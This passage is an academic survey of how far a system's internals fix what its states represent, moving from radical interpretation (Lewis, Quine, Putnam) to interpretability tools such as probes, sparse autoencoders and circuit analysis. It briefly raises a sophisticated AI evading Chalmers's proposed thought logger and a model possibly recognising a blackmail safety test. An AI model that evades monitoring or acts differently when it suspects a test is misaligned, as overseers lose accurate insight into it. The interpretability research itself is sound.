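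Landau and Keren reply that agreement between two models about this need not settle what any of their states represent. The agreement may also be partly accidental. They cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which showed that larger models have more chances to match by accident. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

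Researchers don't always treat such structures as discoveries about the world. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five papers and found that three treated the structures as products of how people build and train networks, while none treated them as existing independently in nature. The sample is small and one person classified all the papers, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

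*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) tries to measure how far a network's structure determines what its parts represent. It defines the ambiguity of a representation as H(I|R), the uncertainty about its interpretation I that remains once we know the representation R. The ambiguity is zero if only one interpretation is possible. A string of bits is highly ambiguous, because one program might decode it as a picture and another as music.

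Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output units, one per digit. He shuffled the units and asked whether someone could tell which digit each stood for using only the similarities between their incoming weights. For example, the weights for 4 might be more similar to those for 9 than to those for 0. He averaged these similarities over five networks whose units he had labelled, then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the units in each of ten other networks to find the closest match to the average. He also trained a separate network, a decoder, to identify units from the similarities.

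Some networks were untrained, some were trained in the standard way, and some were trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units during training (here 20% of those in the middle layers). In a second experiment, a decoder estimated how far each input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in distance that the decoder could predict.

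| Training | Digits identified by matching | Digits identified by decoder | Variation in pixel distance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% | about 0% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% | 84% |
| Dropout | 100% | 75% | 70% |

Guessing would identify 10% of the digits. By the matching method, dropout therefore removed all the ambiguity about the output units, while standard training may have left up to 2.9 of the original 3.3 bits. The two kinds of network recognised digits almost equally well, so an observer who looked only at performance would have missed this difference. Standard training gave the clearer result for the input units, and Lässig doesn't know why.

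Matching did no better than chance with only two units, because the first is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig included more units.

These were very small networks doing a simple task, and the perfect score comes from only ten of them. Lässig examined one layer at a time and looked at weights rather than activity during a task. The method also requires the observer to know that the units stand for digits and to have other networks whose units someone has already labelled. Lässig replies that his methods find structure that is already in the networks instead of imposing it. He also found that a decoder could tell from the weights of dropout networks, with 99.8% accuracy, whether they had been trained on digits or on pictures of clothes. A decoder trained on many kinds of network might therefore need less outside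 information, but it would still have to learn from labelled examples.

The ten possible answers were also easy to tell apart. Lässig's test can show that a unit stands for 3 rather than 8, but it can't show whether the unit represents the number three, the written numeral or a certain arrangement of ink, because these appeared together in the training images, much as flies, food and moving specks appeared together for the frog's ancestors.

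## Working out beliefs and desires from the physical facts

Theories of content usually explain what internal states represent one state at a time, but the philosopher David Lewis considered a whole person at once. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what every particle in his body is doing, what has happened to him, and how he would move in situations that never arise. From these facts, we have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Philosophers call this problem radical interpretation because the interpreter starts with no knowledge of the person's mind or language.

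Lewis wanted to know how far the physical facts determine the mental ones. He did not expect anyone to try this on a real person. He assumed that nothing else determines the mental facts, so if two interpretations of Karl fit all the physical facts and all the correct rules of interpretation, no further fact makes one of them right. The task is more realistic with an AI system, since an engineer can have nearly all the computational facts. Chalmers calls the engineer's version of the problem computational interpretation.

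### How much evidence to allow

W. V. Quine, who started this line of work, allowed the interpreter the least evidence. He imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. She can record which sentences the speaker accepts or rejects, and what is stimulating his senses at the time. Quine thought meaning involves nothing beyond such observable behaviour.

Davidson, who had been Quine's student, allowed the interpreter slightly more evidence. She knows which sentences the speaker holds true, and she connects them with nearby objects and events instead of with stimulation of his senses. But as the abstract of Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) explains, she can't start with detailed information about his beliefs and intentions, because she would have to interpret him to get it.

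Dennett also relies on behaviour, though not only on speech. He recommends taking the "intentional stance" towards a system, which means treating it as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from its beliefs and desires. Chalmers classes Quine, Davidson and Dennett as broadly behaviourist. He thinks such programmes have gradually lost favour to ones like Lewis's, which also use facts about what happens inside the system.

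### Charity

However much evidence an interpreter has, she needs rules for inferring beliefs and meanings from it. Suppose Karl says "Es regnet" whenever it rains. What he says depends both on what his words mean and on what he thinks the weather is like. If he recognises rain, his behaviour suggests that the sentence means that it is raining. If he mistook rain for snow, the same behaviour would suggest that it means that it is snowing. The interpreter could work out either his belief or his meaning from the other, but she doesn't yet know either.

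The interpreter starts with the principle of charity, assuming that Karl is a fairly reasonable person who mostly notices what is in front of him. She can then suppose that he believes it is raining when it is, and work out what his sentence means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, under Davidson's version of the principle she should make the speaker as intelligible as she can, which sometimes means attributing a false belief to him because it makes better sense of what he does.

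In Lewis's version, Karl should believe roughly what we would believe if we had lived his life and seen his evidence. Lewis makes similar allowances for Karl's desires, since Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel. Lewis considers the complaint that this judges Karl by our opinions, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" Other philosophers have proposed different standards. Siantonas (2023), for example, argues that the correct interpretation is the one on which an agent is best disposed to know things.

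Charity still leaves some choices open. Suppose a speaker calls emeralds "blue". She might correctly believe that they are green and use "blue" to mean green, or she might mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought that nothing settles which is right, and that an interpreter can choose either option as long as the interpretation stays consistent.

Lewis hoped to reduce such freedom by adding more principles. The most important is rationalisation, by which Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is truthfulness. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion. Lewis took his principles from common sense about people. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of Karl's behaviour before interpreting his language, so the approach could also apply to a creature that doesn't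 speak.

### Quine's rabbits

Quine doubted that any such method could find the one correct translation. In his best-known example, a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". One translator writes down "rabbit", and another writes down "undetached rabbit part", meaning a part still attached to its rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so the speaker's answers fit both translations.

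The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" would seem to mean the whole rabbit. But this assumes she knows his words for "is the same as". If they mean "is part of the same rabbit as", he would also say yes if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor have tried to strengthen her test, but other philosophers think that Quine can always adjust the translation again.

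Quine also had a more general argument, which starts from the premise that two scientific theories can differ and still fit every possible observation. A translator who accepts one of these theories can translate the speaker as accepting either the same theory or its rival, and everything he says about what he observes will fit either translation. Noam Chomsky objected that scientists always have rival theories that fit the data, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that once we have accepted a theory of nature, it settles the facts about electrons, but even the whole truth about nature would not settle the translation. He concluded that no fact makes one translation correct, a thesis he called the indeterminacy of translation.

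This conclusion depends heavily on Quine's view that behaviour is the only physical evidence relevant to meaning. An observer who could look inside two speakers might find that they reach the same answers through different internal processes, which might be a reason to attribute different theories to them. Critics also object that the argument applies to our own words. It implies that you have no definite meaning in mind when you say "rabbit", which is hard to believe.

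### Two ways to refer

Hilary Putnam argued that knowing which of a speaker's sentences were true would not be enough for an interpreter to determine what the speaker's words refer to. A world with just three animals, Tom the cat, Rex the dog and Polly the parrot, is enough to show why. Only Tom purrs, and the only chasing is Rex chasing Tom. The table gives two ways of connecting a language to this world. The second replaces each animal with the next one on the list, and replaces Polly with Tom.

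| Expression | Ordinary scheme | Shifted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Tom |
| "purrs" | true of Tom | true of Rex |
| "chases" | true of Rex and Tom, in that order | true of Polly and Rex, in that order |

On the ordinary scheme, "Tom purrs" is true because "Tom" refers to Tom and "purrs" applies to him. On the shifted scheme, "Tom" refers to Rex and "purrs" applies to Rex, so the sentence is still true. "Rex purrs" is false on both schemes, since on the shifted one "Rex" refers to Polly and "purrs" doesn't apply to her. "Rex chases Tom" and "Something purrs" are also true on both schemes, and "Tom chases Rex" is false on both.

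The method works for a world of any size. Let s be a permutation of the things in that world, so that each thing has exactly one replacement and is the replacement for exactly one thing. Where the ordinary scheme assigns a to a name and the set F to a predicate, the shifted scheme assigns s(a) and s(F), the set of replacements for the members of F. Since a belongs to F exactly when s(a) belongs to s(F), every sentence keeps its truth value.

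The schemes can agree even about how things might have been if "purrs", on the shifted scheme, applies to whatever comes next on the list after something that purrs. Davidson gave a similar example in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. He thought such alternatives were as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade. Putnam concluded that the world by itself can't fix what our words refer to.

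One reply is that "Tom" refers to Tom because Tom, rather than Rex, causes people to use the name. Putnam answers that this adds one more sentence to our theory, and a shifted scheme can reinterpret the word "cause" as well. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, responds that the correct scheme has to connect names to things that really do cause people to use them, not just make a sentence about causes come out true. A sceptic can keep asking what the word "cause" refers to and never lose the argument, but Lewis points out that this doesn't make the sceptic right.

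### Natural candidates

Lewis thought a causal rule could answer Putnam, but he preferred a rule that favors the more natural of the candidate meanings. Some groupings are more natural than others because their members really are alike. The silver things are a more natural group than the metal things, which are a more natural group than the green things. The "grue" things, which are green up to a certain time and blue after it, are far less natural. If that time is still to come, everything a person has ever called "green" has also been grue. Lewis would say that she means green, because green is the more natural property.

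This also counts against the shifted scheme. Tom, Rex and Polly are equally good candidates for a name to refer to, but purring is a more natural property than coming next on a list after something that purrs. Lewis treated naturalness as a matter of degree that an interpreter must weigh against other considerations. People can refer to very unnatural things if they try, as Lewis did when he referred to a single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

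One objection is that we seldom think about things that are natural by the standards of physics. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* gives the examples of soup, which is surely not a natural kind, and, from Chomsky, water and tea. The sea contains more chemicals besides H2O than a cup of tea does, but we call the liquid in the sea "water" and the liquid in the cup "tea". Which word we use seems to depend on human interests, so a preference for physically natural properties may do too little to select the right interpretation.

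An interpreter could prefer the categories that interest her, but these could misrepresent a lion's thoughts, which presumably depend on what matters to lions. Similarly, an observer of a neural network would need to know which categories are relevant to the network, and that may be part of what she is trying to find out.

### When beliefs and desires trade off

The same problem arises for beliefs and desires even if nobody says anything. Suppose Karl is deciding whether to take an umbrella. His credence in rain is how strongly he believes it will rain, on a scale from 0 to 1. His utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much he wants it. To find the expected utility of a choice, we multiply the utility of each outcome by Karl's credence in it and add the results. If Karl is rational, he makes the choice with the highest expected utility.

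| Interpretation | Choice | Utility if it rains | Utility if it is dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain 0.5 | Take umbrella | 8 | 4 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 |
| Credence in rain 0.5 | Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Credence in rain 0.8 | Take umbrella | 5 | 10 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 |
| Credence in rain 0.8 | Leave umbrella | 0 | 25 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 5 |

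The second interpretation multiplies every utility in the rain column by 0.625 and every utility in the dry column by 2.5. This cancels the change in credence, since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. The expected utilities are the same for these choices and for any others we might offer Karl, as long as his choice doesn't affect the weather. So we can't tell from such choices whether he thinks rain is as likely as not, or thinks it is quite likely but cares more about what happens on dry days.

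Offering him bets doesn't help. Suppose he can have £10 if it rains or £10 if a coin lands heads, and he doesn't mind which. This shows that his credence in rain is 0.5 only if £10 is worth as much to him in the rain as in the dry. On the second interpretation, £10 is worth four times as much to him in the dry, and he would still be indifferent between the bets.

Watching how Karl learns doesn't help us tell the two interpretations apart either. Suppose he hears a forecast that is three times as likely on days when it rains as on days when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, his credence in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.75 on the first interpretation, and from 0.8 to about 0.92 on the second. On either interpretation, taking the umbrella is then worth 2.8 times as much as leaving it. Karl is perfectly rational on both, so a stricter standard of rationality in choosing and learning would not exclude either.

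In 1974 Lewis said that if someone proved that two interpretations could satisfy all his principles perfectly, he would conclude that some principles were missing. He accepted milder indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly, as with a compulsive thief whose desires are confused. Elliott (2023) explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis later expected fit with behaviour and evidence to leave beliefs and desires badly underdetermined, so he added "principles of humanity", which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the subject's life. For example, these principles count against attributing a basic desire for a saucer of mud or an expectation that unexamined emeralds are grue.

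These principles may settle Karl's case. If he has just read that the chance of rain is 80%, and has no reason to distrust the forecast, he ought to have a credence of 0.8 that it will rain. The principles are harder to apply to a language model, because it isn't clear what would be reasonable for something that has read a vast amount about rain but never encountered it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had posed his problem in an "unduly individualistic way", as though Karl were the only one of his kind. An observer of a language model would also have to decide what its kind is. It might be copies of the same model, all language models, or the people who wrote its training text.

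Elliott also reports that Lewis assigned content to a person's whole system of beliefs and desires, and left open whether it divides into separate pieces. As in the case of Mirror Man, an engineer who knew this content might still not know what one activation represents.

### Separating goals from mistakes

So far Karl has chosen rationally, but real people make mistakes. Suppose he misses his train every morning. He may want to catch it but always underestimate how long it takes to get dressed, or he may want to miss it and succeed every time.

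*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem mathematically. It divides an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. A planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and includes all the agent's biases and errors. The agent's policy, π, is what it does in every situation. An explanation fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so she would learn nothing from watching longer.

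Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is very short, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Most of these explanations look absurd, and a scientist would normally reject them by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. They describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

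- Karl wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever he wanted.
- At every moment Karl wants to do exactly what he does, and he does what he wants most.
- At every moment Karl hates exactly what he does, and he does what he hates most.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any explanation that fits, running the planner on the reward function generates Karl's behaviour, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three above adds only a few lines to that description. This is true even if the shortest description uses Karl's real goals and biases, because an absurd explanation can include the same program and treat its output as a reflex.

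Armstrong and Mindermann also show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish the correct goals from their exact opposites. If we reverse Karl's reward function and also reverse his planner, so that it works against whatever he wants, the two changes cancel out and the program becomes only slightly longer. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation was a single character.

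They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A full explanation would have to specify the strength of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds. These complications make the claim plausible, but proving it would take a formal definition of "reasonable", which might itself solve the problem. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on this claim.

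The theorem is compatible with knowing what other people want. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest giving some to machines. For instance, a program could start by assuming that people are roughly rational and then adjust its model of their errors to fit the data. Lewis's principles are also assumptions of this kind. The theorem still holds, so an observer's conclusions about Karl's goals will be only as good as the assumptions she adds.

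An engineer can examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. If she finds a stage at which it predicts and compares outcomes, it isn't acting purely by reflex. But if it gives each option a number and picks the highest, she could still describe the numbers as measures of how bad the options are, and the system as always choosing the worst. She can rule out this description by using the principle that a system which desires something will do what it believes will bring it about. Chalmers considers this principle part of what it is to believe and desire at all. She can't tell from the principle alone whether Karl wants to catch his train. She would also have to find out what he expects to happen when he gets up late.

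### Thought logging

To keep a running record of an AI system's attitudes, Chalmers's thought logger would start from the computational facts about the system and relevant facts about its environment. His sample log is for a system playing chess, and amounts to the following:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | To win the game |
| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
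| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Moves the queen to f8 |

Lewis had suggested a similar format, in which each entry gives an attitude, its strength, the time and a sentence expressing its content. Chalmers would allow attitudes besides belief and desire. He would also like the log to show the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it, where possible.

Chalmers expects that building a system to log an AI system's thoughts will take decades. Since a system may have infinitely many attitudes, the log could be limited to those active at the time, the most important ones, or those that meet some criterion. A full logger would also need a complete theory of what gives states their content. Nobody has one, though Chalmers thinks partial theories are likely to be possible for some systems or attitudes. He warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade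 the logger. And if AI systems one day have moral status like ours, logging their thoughts might violate their privacy.

Some critics doubt that attitudes are the right thing to log. Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms from everyday psychology, and they might suit machines even less well than people. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to refine or replace these categories, but he thinks it is hard to explain either people or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world.

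One could also drop attitudes and predict everything a system does from its algorithm. Chalmers agrees that this may give better predictions. But people may not be able to follow such an explanation, and it would not give the system's reasons for acting. It could also miss what different cases have in common, as when two chess programs with very different code might both sacrifice a queen because each is trying to win.

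Another objection is that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs, since their answers can change with the wording of a question. Chalmers replies that people get many things wrong too. Consistently giving the same wrong answer suggests that a model has a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording, it may have no stable belief on the subject, and a log could record a different judgement each time.

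### Whether a log would depend on its reader

The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* objects that indeterminacy would make a log depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. The objection assumes interpretivism, the view that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation says they are. Such a log might still be useful as a tool, but it would be relative to the interpreter and would not be a discovery about the system. According to the abstract, one could avoid this result by rejecting interpretivism or by justifying constraints on rationality or behaviour strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

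Requiring ideal rationality would not be enough to choose between the two interpretations of Karl and his umbrella, since both meet that requirement. It could also give the wrong answer, because we might have to conclude that Karl wanted to miss his train. Elliott stresses that Lewis required people to be only roughly rational, which leaves room for mistakes. To choose between the umbrella interpretations, we would need constraints on what it is reasonable to believe or want, and those are hard to justify for a system unlike us.

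An engineer seems to have better prospects if she rejects interpretivism. If a state's content depends on what it carries information about and how the system uses it, she can look for one state that tracks the chance of rain and another that tracks how much the outcomes matter, each changing separately from the other. Finding both would give her a reason to prefer one credence over the other, even though the behaviour fits either. But some systems may store only the product of the two quantities, and 0.5 × 8 and 0.8 × 5 both give 4. Logging a separate credence for such a system would add a distinction that isn't in the system.

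How much this matters depends on what the log is for. Someone who only wants to predict whether Karl will take his umbrella can use either interpretation, as long as she doesn't combine the credence from one with the utilities from the other. But if it rains on half of all days like this one, Karl's credence is accurate on the first interpretation and much too high on the second. An engineer who wants to know whether a model misjudged its situation, or judged it correctly but cared about the wrong things, needs to know which interpretation is right.

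## Reading content from activations, and why several readings fit

An engineer looking for one internal state that tracks the chance of rain, and another that tracks how much the outcomes matter, has to recognise them among thousands of unlabelled numbers. The usual tool is a probe, the kind of small classifier used in Harding's test. Probes are easy to train, but their success is harder to interpret. The best-studied case is the Othello model from 2022. It is tiny and old by current standards, but researchers can work out the true state of the board and check their readings against it.

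### Training a probe

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on the move lists of 20 million random games. After each move, every one of the model's eight layers produces an activation of 512 numbers. To train a probe for one square, a researcher does the following:

1. She runs the model on many games and saves the activations from one layer.
2. She replays the same games with an ordinary program and notes whether the square was black, white or empty after each move.
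3. She gives the probe 512 weights for each of the three answers. The probe multiplies the activation by each set of weights, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. She adjusts the weights until its answers match her notes as often as possible.
4. She tests the probe on positions she held back from training.

A linear probe only multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds the results. Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than the 27% or so for probes of an untrained copy of the model with random weights. Non-linear probes, which have an extra layer of their own, were wrong 1.7% of the time in the trained model's best layer but about 25% of the time in the untrained model. The researchers concluded that the trained model represents the board in a non-linear form.

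*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the probe in this experiment, rather than the model, may have computed the board state, since a non-linear probe can do some computation of its own. This is somewhat less likely because the same kind of probe could not recover the board state from the untrained copy's activations.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough if it was trained on different categories. They trained it to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and it was right 99.6% of the time in the best layer. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed set of weights can pick out "black" on both. Li and colleagues had missed this simple representation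 of the board because they looked for the categories people use, black and white. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that "mine", "yours" and "empty" also worked for models trained on several variants of the game.

Even a nearly perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract. In a board game, the list of moves determines the board position, so anything that preserves the list also contains the position.

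A probe's score also means little by itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with a floor, which is the best score anyone could get from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score anyone could get from the whole input:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small models to combine the results of several scientific studies, and used probes to predict how precise the combined evidence was. When he switched to a different kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less to find, not because the model's representation had got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the range between them that the probe recovered was 0.78 before the switch and 0.82 after it. Garg also re-examined four influential studies that had used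 probes to argue that models represent geography, the Othello board, truth and the demographics of their users. Some of these claims held up, but for others the input text alone accounted for most of the probe's success.

### Changing an activation to see what happens

A model may contain information that it never uses. To test whether the Othello model uses the board information in its activations, Li and colleagues changed that information. They chose a square, adjusted the activation little by little until the probe classified the disc there as the other colour, and let the model continue its computation. They had to repeat the change in each later layer, because the model otherwise tended to restore the original board from information it still had about earlier moves. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

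The change reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce. Such boards could not have appeared in training, so the predictions could not have come from memory of what usually comes next. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler method. They added the "mine" direction from their linear probe to the activation, and the average fell to 0.10.

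This is good evidence that the model uses the board, as use-based theories of content require, but not that it relies on the board alone. Late in the game the model often computes its moves before the board, as noted earlier, and Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found further signs of other mechanisms. They could describe 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer with short rules, such as being active when a certain diagonal makes a move legal. They then switched off the units for one such pattern. Outside the centre of the board, this nearly eliminated the move in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8% of those where a different pattern did. So the units contribute to what their rules describe, but in most positions something else kept the move available.

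The model may also have learned something narrower than a full board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that when many different descriptions of a situation can be predicted from a model's activations, a probe can't show which one the model is using. They instead trained models further on small invented tasks and looked at how they generalised. A model organised around the board should treat two games alike if they have led to the same position, but the Othello models generalised more as if they were organised around which moves were legal next. This doesn't contradict the earlier interventions, which tested how the model predicts moves, not what it carries over to a new task. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the interventions are evidence of a learned representation of the board that helps the model predict, but don't show that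 the model could form new representations, as "understanding the world" might suggest.

### Features and their labels

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a large dictionary of features from the activations themselves. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe how they work. An encoder turns an activation into a list of strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary, and most of these are zero. Each feature has its own direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. A decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up to rebuild the activation. Training tries to make the following total as small as possible:

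total = rebuilding error + λ × penalty for using many features

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. When λ is higher, the autoencoder uses fewer features for each activation but reconstructs the activation less accurately.

The features come without names. To label one, a researcher or another language model reads the passages of text on which it is active and looks for what they have in common. If they all mention Einstein, the label is "Einstein". The label is a guess, based on a sample of text, about what information the feature carries. Different labels may fit the same sample, much as "fly" and "food" both fit what sets off the frog's detector. And since the label is based only on what activates the feature, researchers must still intervene on the feature to learn what it does.

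Even a correct label gives only a concept, such as "Einstein", not a proposition. Probe results for the Othello board are closer to propositions, because each amounts to "this square is mine". But using a separate probe for each square doesn't show whether the model has a single concept of "mine" that it applies to all of them. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) therefore uses probes that treat squares and colours as distinct concepts.

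A feature's label doesn't show the model's attitude toward the content either. Suppose the engineer in the blackmail test finds that a feature labelled "safety test" is active while Claude reads her scenario. Claude may believe it is in a test, or it may have considered and rejected the idea, and the label fits both.

### Choosing the axes

So far we have assumed that an activation has definite parts for a feature or probe to pick out. But the same activation can be divided up in more than one way. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and the next step multiplies it by the weights (2, −1) and adds the results:

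3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5

Now describe the same activation differently. Replace the first number with the sum of the two, which is 4, and leave the second as it is. If we change the weights to (2, −3), the output stays the same:

4 × 2 + 1 × (−3) = 5

This works for every activation, because 2x − y always equals 2(x + y) − 3y. Suppose the network reads restaurant reviews, x measures praise for the food, and y measures complaints about the service. In the new description, the first number, x + y, measures how opinionated the review is. One observer would report that the network represents praise and complaints, and another that it represents strength of opinion and complaints. Like the shifted scheme for Tom, Rex and Polly, the second description makes two changes that cancel out.

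A linear probe would do equally well with either description, since it can adjust its weights in the same way. Interventions don't settle the matter either. If we raise complaints by 1 and hold the first number constant, the output falls by 1 in the old description, where the first number is praise, and by 3 in the new one, where it is strength of opinion. Both results are correct. The observer must therefore choose her axes before she can decide what an intervention on complaints should hold constant.

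One reason to choose the original axes would be that the network treats them differently from others. At certain steps, many networks replace each negative number with zero, so an activation of (3, −1) would become (3, 0). In the new description the same activation is (2, −1), and replacing the negative number there gives (2, 0), a different activation from the first result. A network with this step therefore works along its original axes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the idea that networks encode information along such axes the privileged bases hypothesis. The main difficulty with this hypothesis is that individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the axes that matter to the mechanism may not be the ones along which its states are easy to interpret.

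Sparse autoencoders choose axes differently, favouring those that need few active features at a time. Leask and colleagues show why this may not produce a unique set of features. A network might represent shapes that are circles, squares or triangles, each coloured red, green or blue. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each shape and each colour, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no new information about the network.

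They tested whether this happens in practice with eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The autoencoders ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 features. When they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, some made the rebuilt activations more accurate, so the smaller one had been missing something. Others made the activations less accurate because they repeated information the smaller one already had. They also trained autoencoders on the features of other autoencoders and found that many features split into simpler ones. The "Einstein" feature split into several, including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

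Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain features that can be broken down further. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct set of features exists, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but the size she chooses then partly determines whether her report mentions Einstein or a famous German scientist.

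### Several circuits for one task

The choice can also concern which part of a network carries out a task. Researchers call such a part a circuit. The small network below outputs yes if exactly one of its two inputs is on, a task called "exclusive or". It has four units, each equal to 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds units 1, 3 and 4, subtracts unit 2, and outputs yes if the total is above 0.5.

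| Inputs on | Unit 1 (at least one on) | Unit 2 (both on) | Unit 3 (only the first on) | Unit 4 (only the second on) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units 1 and 2 can do the task on their own by checking that at least one input is on but not both. Units 3 and 4 can also do it on their own, by checking whether only the first input is on or only the second. Of the 16 ways to choose which units to keep, six still give the right answer every time. An observer who stopped at the first working set she found could describe it accurately and still miss that the network also does the task in another way.

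Each circuit also has more than one interpretation. We could say that unit 2 is 1 when both inputs are on, or that it is 0 when the inputs are "not both on", and so treat it as representing either condition. The difference is more than wording in a real network, where nobody has labeled the columns with these conditions.

Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 by training small networks on logical functions and checking every candidate explanation. They used the field's two main strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its variables. The match is perfect only if intervening on the activations always has the effect the algorithm predicts.

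Neither strategy led to a single explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and one algorithm could match it in several places. Researchers can check every candidate only in very small networks, so these experiments don't show how many explanations would fit a language model. But larger networks have more parts that could perform the same computation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that different analysis methods can produce different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model.

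### When any algorithm fits

The second strategy depends on how freely the observer can match activations to variables. Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

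To check whether a model uses this algorithm, a researcher runs the model on two sentences in which the giver comes in different positions. She takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable in one sentence and uses it to replace the same part in the other. If she has found the right part, the model should answer with the wrong name, as the algorithm would if its variable were changed. She measures how often the model's answer matches the algorithm's after such swaps.

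The variable may be spread over many numbers, so she first has to re-express the activation along new axes, as in the restaurant example. She does this with a mapping trained to maximize the score. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

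One of these assumptions is that every input produces a different activation. An unrestricted mapping can then in effect identify the input from the activation and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. Another is that every answer results from some activation, so the mapping can convert the changed value into an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires. A perfect score is therefore no evidence of how the network computes its answers, because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm.

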